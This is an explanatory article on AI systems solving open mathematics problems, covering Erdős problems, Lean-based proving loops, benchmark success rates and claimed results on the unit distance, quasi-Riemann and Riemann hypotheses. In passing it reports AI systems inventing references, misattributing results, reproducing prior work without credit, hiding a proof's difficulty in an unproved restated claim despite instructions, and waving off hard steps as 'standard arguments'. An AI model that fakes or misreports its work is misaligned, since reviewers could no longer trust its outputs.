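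Problem 654 shows how easy a new solution can be. Take *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle. Erdős asked whether some point must have close to *n* different distances to the others, and admitted that this was "perhaps too optimistic". Aletheia put half the points on each coordinate axis, in pairs mirrored about the origin. Any point on one axis is equally far from both members of a pair on the other, so the *n*/2 points on the other axis give it only *n*/4 distances. The points on its own axis give it fewer than *n*/2, for a total below three-quarters of *n*. To keep any four points from lying on a circle, Aletheia used powers of 2 on one axis and powers of 3 on the other. In other papers Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this construction. Aletheia tried that version too and got it wrong, so the team counts 654 as only partly solved.

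### Copying and rediscovery

The team's hardest job was to establish whether a solution was new. They once counted nine new autonomous solutions, but the number fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier work. None of the reductions came from mathematical errors, so checking the proofs in Lean would not have prevented them.

It can also be unclear where an AI got its solution. In its reasoning log for problem 1089, Aletheia never opens the Bannais' 1981 paper but mentions the sequel many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without credit. Aletheia's solution to problem 935 looks more like an independent rediscovery. After the study came out, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that he had posted the same construction in November 2025 on the page of a different Erdős problem.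 According to its log, Aletheia hadn't visited that page, and the comment was too recent to have been in the training data.

A further test suggests that finding papers and solving problems depend on somewhat different abilities. The team gave the same 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think, the model underlying Aletheia, with about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia had used. It solved eight, including all four problems whose earlier solutions people found afterwards, but only one of the five that Aletheia had solved by locating a paper. Aletheia's extensive training in web search may explain the difference, though 13 problems are too few to be sure.

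Even when a model can search the internet, someone still needs to read the papers it cites. The team found that models without internet access often invented references, while Aletheia mostly cited real papers but sometimes credited them with results they didn't contain. For problem 1105, it found the right work but made up the publication details of a paper that was still unpublished.

### Why 13 in 700 is not a success rate

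Aletheia's 13 successes on 700 Erdős problems include both new solutions and solutions found in the literature. The 700 problems were labeled open, but at least nine already had published solutions, and nobody knows how many others did. Jiang and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that Aletheia could solve about 2 percent of open Erdős problems.

Counting only the four new solutions doesn't fix the problem, because it is still unknown how many of the problems were truly open and how many of the solutions that Aletheia's checker rejected were correct. Earlier versions of the four solutions may also turn up. Feng and colleagues call their count "at best, an upper bound on novelty" and find it plausible that people worked out all of these results years ago but didn't think them worth publishing. They conclude that most of the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure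 rather than hard.

Of the gradable answers that Aletheia had already approved, 13 in 200, or 6.5 percent, survived human checking. That was a discouraging rate in December 2025 for a mathematician deciding whether to read such answers. The rate is for one system using a model from November 2025, and the team reports that the model it had by January was substantially stronger.

Wider tallies have similar problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveys AI-assisted results and overlaps heavily with Bloom's list. It treats its collection as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of open problems solved.

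### Retrieval as useful work

Literature finds are still useful. Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians have spent non-trivial effort on Erdős problems that already had solutions. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through literature search. A human expert could have made many of these finds, but few experts have time to check hundreds of minor questions against decades of papers in neighbouring fields. A correct reference also closes a problem with little further work, since someone has already written the proof.

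Other lists of problems need the same checking. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection of open research problems whose compilers used AI agents to audit each problem's status. They dropped a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running list of problems in group theory, because its answer was already in the literature. They also rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a famous question in logic, because that version follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis.

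### Overlooked results for agent foundations

Agent foundations could plausibly benefit from the same kind of search. It borrows from logic, economics and information theory, and much of the work appears in online posts that specialists in those subjects may never see. Its researchers also coin their own terms. A "natural latent" is a variable that captures what two or more observed variables share and that one can recover from each of them. In 1973 the information theorists Peter Gács and János Körner studied a closely related idea, "common information", which is the part of two variables that one can compute from either alone. Economists have written for decades about the principal–agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work to a person with different goals and better information.

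However, a related result does not necessarily solve the problem. The Bannais' remark settles problem 1089 because both questions are precise and a one-line argument shows that they are the same. In agent foundations, whether an old result applies often depends on whether its assumptions still make sense. For example, standard principal–agent models assume that the person delegating knows which actions are available to the other party and can work out how it will respond to incentives. An agent that builds a more intelligent successor may not know what actions the successor can take or how it will respond to incentives.

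An AI's tendency to interpret a question in the easiest way would also do more damage in agent foundations. Even on Bloom's list, where most questions are short and fairly exact, 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers addressed the wrong question. A literature search is therefore most promising for questions about definitions that someone has already written down, such as the conditions under which a natural latent exists. For these, a person can at least check whether an old theorem has the right assumptions and conclusion.

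## New proofs of stated conjectures, and how often they succeed

Most open problems need a general proof, which a search for constructions usually can't supply and a literature search can find only if somebody has already written it. Since late 2025, AI systems have also written new proofs, and several groups have measured how often they succeed on fixed lists of problems. The results range from 0 of 68 problems to 9 of 10, largely because the groups chose very different problems.

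### The proving loop

Most of these systems work in a loop:

1. A language model drafts an argument.
2. A checker looks for mistakes.
3. The model reads the checker's objections and repairs the draft.
4. The draft goes back to the checker, until it passes or the budget runs out.

The checker can be a second language model that reads proofs in ordinary prose. Liu compares this to a mathematician working with a referee, and describes a larger system, Danus, as a research group whose members share a network of verified facts. But the second model may approve a bad proof, as Aletheia's checker did with 137 fundamentally wrong answers to Erdős problems.

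*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes its proofs in Lean, a stricter checker. A person states the conjecture and writes "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where the proof should be. The language model replaces the placeholder with an attempted proof, which often divides the problem into smaller claims with their own placeholders. After every edit Lean reports any errors, and the model uses them to revise the proof. If placeholders remain at the end of a session, the model adds a note on the findings so far, and the next session starts from there. The proof is finished when no placeholders remain and a separate program has confirmed that the original statement is unchanged.

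The team's most elaborate agent also keeps a collection of partial proofs and builds on the better ones, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. AlphaEvolve can rank programs by score, but Lean doesn't score partial proofs, so the team had a cheaper language model compare them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and used the results to compute ratings like those of chess players.

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of failed runs. The model often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the conjecture in slightly different form, and it kept doing this after the team told it not to. In other cases it relied on made-up theorems that it attributed to the literature. Lean doesn't accept a proof with either kind of gap, whereas a human referee would have to notice the gap.

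### Problems 728, 1051 and 1196

In January 2026, two AI systems together solved Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes it as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI without human help.

The problem is about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The goal is to find how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. With *a* = 5, *b* = 3 and *n* = 6, the gap is 2, and the condition holds because 720 divides 1,440. With *a* = 6, *b* = 4 and *n* = 8, the gap is again 2, but the condition fails because 17,280 doesn't divide 80,640.

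Without further conditions, the question is trivial. If *a* equals *n*, the gap equals *b* and the two products are identical, so the gap can be as large as you like. The wording on Bloom's website was vague, and nobody was sure exactly what Erdős had meant to ask.

Kevin Barreto, who ran the AI systems, announced a proof on 4 January. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, which Harmonic's Aristotle had turned into a proof in Lean. But the proof covered only one reading of the question. People on the forum agreed on what the problem should say and treated Barreto's result as partial. The next day he asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could extend its argument to their version. It replied that it could, and Aristotle produced the new Lean proof on 6 January.

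The corrected statement rules out *a* = *n* by requiring *a* and *b* to lie between ε*n* and (1 − ε)*n*, for a fixed ε between 0 and ½. The theorem is that for any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂, infinitely many choices of *a*, *b* and *n* satisfy the condition with a gap between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n*.

The proof takes *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, so the gap is *k*. It then has to show that the number of ways to choose *k* objects from *m* + *k* divides the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m*. You can check this one prime at a time. By a theorem of Kummer, a prime *p* divides the number of ways to choose *m* objects from 2*m* exactly as many times as there are carries when you add *m* to itself in base *p*. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and 11 + 11 = 110 involves two carries, so the number of ways to choose 3 objects from 6, which is 20, is divisible by 2 exactly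 twice.

A good *m* therefore produces many carries for every small prime. In addition, none of the next *k* numbers can be divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. The proof counts the numbers between *M* and 2*M* that fail either condition and shows that, when *M* is large, they don't make up the whole range. The range therefore contains at least one good *m*, and since this is true for every large *M*, there are infinitely many.

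Some people thought the second argument depended on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant the AI hadn't solved the problem alone. Barreto explained that the argument didn't depend on one, and Terence Tao vouched for the result. But the AI was autonomous only in producing the proof, because people chose the problem and worked out how it should be stated.

The forum user KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one here and found none. Still, the result was within reach of a specialist. Carl Pomerance, who had published on similar questions in 2015, said on 11 January that he could get much the same result by modifying his old argument. He needed an extra lemma, which turned out to be identical to one in the AI's proof. By then AI systems had also solved problems 729 and 401, which needed only modifications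 of the argument for 728.

Aletheia's four new solutions include one to Problem 1051, which dates from 1980. The problem concerns sequences of whole numbers that grow doubly exponentially, such as 2, 4, 16, 256, where each number is the square of the one before. Multiplying each number by the next and adding up the reciprocals of the products gives the sum 1/(2 × 4) + 1/(4 × 16) + 1/(16 × 256) and so on. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether such a sum must be irrational, and Aletheia proved that it must. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a Lean proof of the theorem, so confirming it no longer depends on a human reading the proof.

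GPT-5.4 Pro helped solve problem 1196, one of a group of questions about divisibility within sets of whole numbers. The method used in the proof also applies to problem 164, about sets in which no number divides another, and to problem 1217, about infinite chains in which each number divides the next. Math Inc.'s agent Gauss wrote out the proof of 1196 in roughly 4,000 lines of Lean.

### AlphaProof Nexus and later runs

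The AlphaProof Nexus team tested its most elaborate agent on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, an open collection of conjectures written in Lean. The agent settled nine of them, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each. Experts then checked that the Lean statements matched the original questions.

One of the nine, problem 125, had been open since 1996. Let *A* be the numbers that need only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and let *B* be the numbers that need only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question was whether the sums of a member of *A* and a member of *B* always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers as you count upward. The agent proved that they don't, because however far you count, the share will later fall as close to zero as you like.

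The nine statements include parts and variants of problems, so "nine Erdős problems" is a generous description. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that they come from seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. Of the other three, it settled two of the three parts of problem 12, only a variant of problem 138, and two of the three readings of problem 741.

The team later gave the nine statements to its basic agent, which has no collection of partial proofs and can't call another prover. It solved all of them, although it cost two to five times as much as the elaborate agent on the hardest two. Smaller models in the same basic loop couldn't solve any of the nine. These results suggest that the language model matters more than the rest of the agent.

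The team also tried the elaborate agent on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which catalogs sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and it proved 44. Google's Gemini model had selected the conjectures from a pool of 2,649 and translated them into Lean. It was instructed to choose good candidates for automatic proof and leave out famous problems. To catch mistakes in the translation, the team required the agent to prove that each formal definition produced the right first few terms of its sequence.

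Three months later a much simpler method did better on the same conjectures. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave ordinary language models a few basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492, or 30 percent, at an average of $10 per success. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to search made no difference.

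Part of the improvement may not be real, because Adamczewski didn't check whether the formal statements matched the original conjectures, whereas Tsoukalas and colleagues had people review each of their 44 successes. Faulty statements are likely to be easier to settle than correct ones, so some of the 147 results may not settle the original conjectures. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of them, and 47 percent concern sequences whose encyclopedia entries list no links or references.

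The most recent of these runs is from October 2026. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a simple Lean loop built at Meta, which they ran with GPT-5.6 Sol on 236 open statements from Formal Conjectures. The loop settled eight. It also produced short disproofs of several statements that turned out to be faulty. One was a Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago. The Lean version was false because it was missing a condition.

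The same system solved 78 of 100 already settled conjectures from the collection. Some of those solutions may have been in the model's training data, and problems that people have solved also tend to be easier, so a high score on solved research problems is a poor guide to performance on open ones.

### First Proof

Lean runs leave out any question that is hard to state in Lean. First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, tests proofs written in ordinary language. Its problems come from the contributors' own research, and the contributors have proved the answers but haven't published them. A model therefore can't find the proofs online, but everyone knows that they exist.

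*First Proof* set out the first ten questions in February 2026. The organisers encrypted the answers, and anyone could try the questions for a week. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed solutions to two questions, pending an audit. The organisers did no formal grading. According to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proofs second batch of math problems test AI*, some submissions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much of the work humans had done. This batch therefore gives no usable success rate.

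For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first tried their problems on several commercial models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten that made the final list. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten without human help. Two or three expert referees graded each answer without knowing which system had written it, and an answer passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

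Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One system's correct proof for a problem about random processes used a different approach from the human proof and impressed the referees. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

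The referees found some of the faults that Lean detects automatically. The systems tended to write out the routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes saying that they followed from "standard arguments". They did best on problems that resembled published results. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that its contributor had published for a similar question. Several answers copied his terminology and even his labels without citing him. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later compiled the referees' objections to 16 of the proofs and counted 24 separate errors.

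First Proof released the results of its third batch of ten problems on 14 October 2026. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine correct answers for ProofCouncil, an academic system that had also taken part in the second batch, and seven for GPT-6 Astra. Three other systems got four, three and none. The one with three, which used Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, so a bad answer could score lower than no answer. The best result is clearly higher than in June, but the problems were new, so an easier batch could explain some of the difference.

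### FrontierMath's open problems

Epoch AI runs two tests on problems that nobody had solved when it chose them. One of them, FrontierMath Open Problems, has 50 problems whose answer is a construction, and the mathematician who contributes a problem must also write a program to check answers. These programs have the same weaknesses as other scorers, and in July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their programs couldn't reliably recognise a correct solution. Epoch also estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems can't be solved, since the required object may not exist.

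FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by requiring a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems on his site. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

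One of the two was problem 126, about the primes that divide a product of sums. The other was problem 74, about colouring the points of an infinite network so that linked points have different colours. It concerns networks in which every finite piece would need only two colours if you removed a few links, and the number of links to remove grows very slowly with the size of the piece. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if the growth is slow enough.

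Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved three more problems, including problem 1, the 1931 question about sets with distinct totals. It had already disproved that conjecture in the main run, but Epoch had metered Astra at about half its real price. The solution actually cost $405, so it didn't count.

Success depends partly on luck, because repeat attempts at the same problem can have different results. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problem 1 in only two of four. It solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. It made two to five full attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved, and all 172 of those attempts failed.

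These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean, particularly if the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks, which the model must then prove as well.

### Selection and hidden failures

The best result on each list depends heavily on how its compilers chose the problems:

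| Test | Basis of selection | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | Every statement available in Lean at the time | 9 of 353 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | Gemini's choice of promising, less famous conjectures | 44 of 492 |
| OEIS Open, $50 limit | The same conjectures | 147 of 492 |
| h1 | Open statements in Formal Conjectures | 8 of 236 |
| First Proof, second batch | Unpublished results with short human proofs | 6 or 7 of 10 |
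| First Proof, third batch | Ten new research-level problems | 9 of 10 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 limit | Bloom's choice of difficult and interesting problems | 2 of 68 |

Open problems differ too much for any of these figures to be AI's general success rate. First Proof's contributors had already found short proofs for their problems, while a conjecture on Bloom's list may need a theory that nobody has developed. The OEIS figures are probably most informative about neglected questions of moderate difficulty.

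Most announcements don't include a success rate. Adamczewski criticises several well-known results for this omission, including ten that OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems its AI had tried. It also didn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much people helped the AI.

Leaving out failures also makes solutions look much cheaper than they are. The successful attempts in FrontierMath Erdős cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all their attempts, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, which also excludes the cost of the 344 failures.

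Headline counts can also grow while the main question stays open. Problem 138 concerns the van der Waerden numbers. *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* such that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to *N* in two colours contains *k* evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, *W*(3) is 9. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the question of whether *W*(*k*) grows faster than every exponential. AlphaProof Nexus proved that the difference between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grows without limit, and h1 later proved that *W*(*k*)/2ᵏ does too. Both results are new, and each counts as a success in its own tally, but neither answers the question Bloom chose.

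But a low success rate can go out of date within months. The rate on the OEIS conjectures rose sharply between May and August 2026, even allowing for some faulty statements, so current scores are weak evidence that AI will remain unable to solve a particular problem.

### Which fields the proofs come from

AI-assisted proofs now extend well beyond Erdős's favourite subjects. For example, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* lists as proved a 1987 problem of Katz in algebra and a 1989 conjecture of Talagrand in probability, both in manuscripts credited to AI research agents. Proofs written directly in Lean cover fewer areas. Tsoukalas and colleagues say their successes are concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often split into manageable parts.

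These tests include little logic, but the second batch of First Proof had a problem in computability theory, the branch of logic that studies what programs can compute. Agent foundations uses this theory to describe agents that reason about other programs. Neither that batch nor the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős included a problem from game theory or decision theory, so we can't infer much from them about how well AI would do on such problems.

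The result closest to game theory is one by AlphaProof Nexus on an algorithm for min-max problems, in which one quantity is chosen to make a function small and another to make it large. A two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has this form. The team asked for a proof that the algorithm approaches a solution at a certain speed, but left open how its step sizes should change over time. The agent found a new rule for the step sizes and proved that it works. So a person doesn't have to fix every detail in advance, provided the statement makes clear what the missing piece must achieve.

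Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems. They limited First Proof to proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring how well an AI does this other work.

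## The major conjectures resolved in 2026

The Jacobian counterexample of July 2026 and several other results from that year answered questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. They are evidence that AI was doing more than solving easy questions that mathematicians had neglected. Early in the year, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted this, because most of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved by then were obscure, and some were no harder than student exercises.

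### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair contains two points, so a large grid has about 2*n* pairs. A finer grid, with spacing 1/5, has more. Two of its points are one unit apart if they are separated by five steps along one axis, or by three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 neighbours at distance 1, so a large grid has about 6*n* pairs.

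Erdős chose the spacing to get as many of these combinations as possible. The number of pairs then grows like *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of *n*, but the exponent falls towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, which would rule out any fixed exponent above 1. He could prove only that the exponent is at most 3/2, using the fact that two different unit circles cross in at most two points. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered this bound to 4/3 in 1984.

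According to Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI used an internal model to disprove the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. The result shows that, for arbitrarily large n, some sets of n points in the plane have more than n^c pairs at distance 1, where c is a fixed exponent above 1.

The disproof starts from Erdős's grid, with each point (*a*, *b*) written as the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. In this number system 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1 and is one of the 12 directions in the example above. The prime 13 also factors and gives (5 + 12*i*)/13. Multiplying such numbers together gives more directions of length 1. Each new prime that factors therefore adds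 directions but also requires a finer grid, so it helps to have many small primes that factor, and only about half of the ordinary primes do.

OpenAI's model used larger number systems in which many more small primes factor. The whole numbers in each system form a grid in a space of many dimensions, which one can project onto the plane. These grids usually become more spread out as the number systems get larger, which reduces the number of unit distances, but Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build an endless tower of number systems that avoids this. The new part of the argument was connecting this theory to a question about points in the plane. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) note in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that constructing such towers isn't new, and that Erdős's grid is the same construction applied to the simplest number system.

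Their paper gives a short, human-checked version of the proof. Sawin then gave an explicit value for the exponent, which the original proof had left unspecified. Others soon tried to raise it, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion that began the day after OpenAI's announcement. The best possible exponent is still unknown.

### Ten results and a claim about fluids

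In August OpenAI announced ten more results and supplied Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that some Lean commands hand part of the checking to a compiler, so accepting a proof that uses them means trusting the compiler as well as Lean's small kernel. The Lean proofs are still strong evidence that the ten theorems are true, but we can't calculate a success rate without a count of failures.

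OpenAI's next announcement, in September, was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always keeps doing so, or whether its velocity can become infinite. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute's official description lists four acceptable proofs. Two would show that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. The other two would show that the flow can break down, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically, and these allow a smooth outside force.

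OpenAI claimed to prove that a fluid can break down when an outside force acts on it. The force makes the problem easier because whoever writes the proof can choose it. The result fits the official terms, but it doesn't show that a fluid can break down without such a force.

On the same day, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released their own proofs that some fluid equations break down under a smooth force, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge is the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, and Buckmaster is a professor at New York University. On 20 November the pair announced a Navier–Stokes solution that the newsletter Understanding AI describes as stronger than OpenAI's. The newsletter treats OpenAI's result as a solution too, but *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven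 the Riemann hypothesis*, a late-November opinion article in Live Science, calls OpenAI's solution "apparent" and says it remains to be seen whether it will survive scrutiny.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Understanding AI counts 706 results in them, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377. Some manuscripts give alternative proofs of the same theorem, which may explain part of the difference. For example, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) cites two OpenAI preprints that prove versions of one result.

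That result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, got most of the attention. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number *s* and returns another. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, but these zeros are easy to explain. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that their real part is always 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion such zeros, all of which have real part 1/2, but however many are checked, there could still be an exception with a larger imaginary part.

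The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula estimates how many primes lie below *x*. For a million it gives about 78,630, and the true number is 78,498. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that the real part of a zero never exceeds some fixed number below 1. OpenAI's main preprint proved this for 7/8, which means the error grows no faster than about *x* to the power 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring some smaller factors, the 7/8 bound limits the error there to about 10²¹, and the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

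Even so, the weaker statement was a major advance, because mathematicians had been unable to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that he had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. He added that the argument uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together.

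OpenAI's paper was 49 pages long, but within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could condense the proof to half a page, Superinteressante reports. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. Others proved the theorem in new ways. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026), for example, uses complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are both fractions.

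The release also included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number very close to 1 at which an *L*-function equals zero. These functions are relatives of the zeta function, and mathematicians use them to study questions such as how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Such a zero would badly upset the expected pattern of the primes. OpenAI's general version of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis also covers these functions, so it rules out such zeros.

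Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* describes how people then competed to simplify the separate Landau–Siegel proof. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant version by talking to GPT-6 Astra, and added that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, who had run the AI systems on Erdős problem 728, produced a three-page version. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck.

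Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told the magazine that many number theorists of his generation had always found the Riemann hypothesis too daunting, but that he and others had spent decades trying to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros. In one respect, the less famous result on Landau–Siegel zeros is better evidence against the view that AI solves only neglected problems, because experts had tried hard to prove it and failed.

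### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The month before, Terence Tao had suggested that a proof might come in 2050. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, said that a proof of the hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

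Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but proved a new result about the zeta function. This time Claude had a better starting point and an expert to guide it. Alpöge says serious work lasted from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's note at length in a post. Alpöge had been trying to combine two different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" problem. He chose the real problem that most resembled it and steered Claude there, after which, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The result therefore doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof from the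 statement alone.

### Stepanov's method and the chain of theta lifts

The proof builds on work that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. The Riemann hypothesis has an easier counterpart, proved long ago, that concerns equations over a finite number system rather than whole numbers and primes. For example, suppose two numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by 5. One would expect the equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 to have about five solutions, and it has eight. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the number of solutions differs from five by at most 2√5, or about 4.5. For a larger prime *p*, the number of solutions differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*.

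Stepanov limited the number of solutions by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If this polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. The bound is much stronger if each zero is repeated, as in (*x* − 2)³, where the zero at 2 counts three times. If a polynomial of degree 100 has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most ten solutions. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and one establishes it by taking derivatives.

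Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what could correspond to multiplicity in the original problem. Alpöge's note describes a substitute made from theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one kind of symmetry into an automorphic form with another. Automorphic forms are functions with so much symmetry that their values in a small region determine them everywhere. Ideas from the toy problem led Alpöge and Claude to consider applying many theta lifts in a row, with each lift imitating one repeat of a zero.

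They then needed to know how long the chain should be. Claude suggested √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge writes that Claude had tens of such ideas, and that this one, for example, would be enough to astonish other mathematicians.

Hindustan Times reports that he isn't yet an expert on the parts of the method that Claude worked out, and that he based his description of them on a machine-written summary. He warns that his description "might make zero sense". The Lean proof doesn't depend on whether his description is right.

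### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge released the proof as a Lean library instead of an ordinary paper. The library has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Understanding AI. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib announced that the proof was correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a nonprofit that develops the language, endorsed their statement.

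IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the statement, which gives four reasons for confidence:

1. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same raw proof file.
3. The library proves that exact statement. The communities put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matches Alpöge's theorem.
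4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

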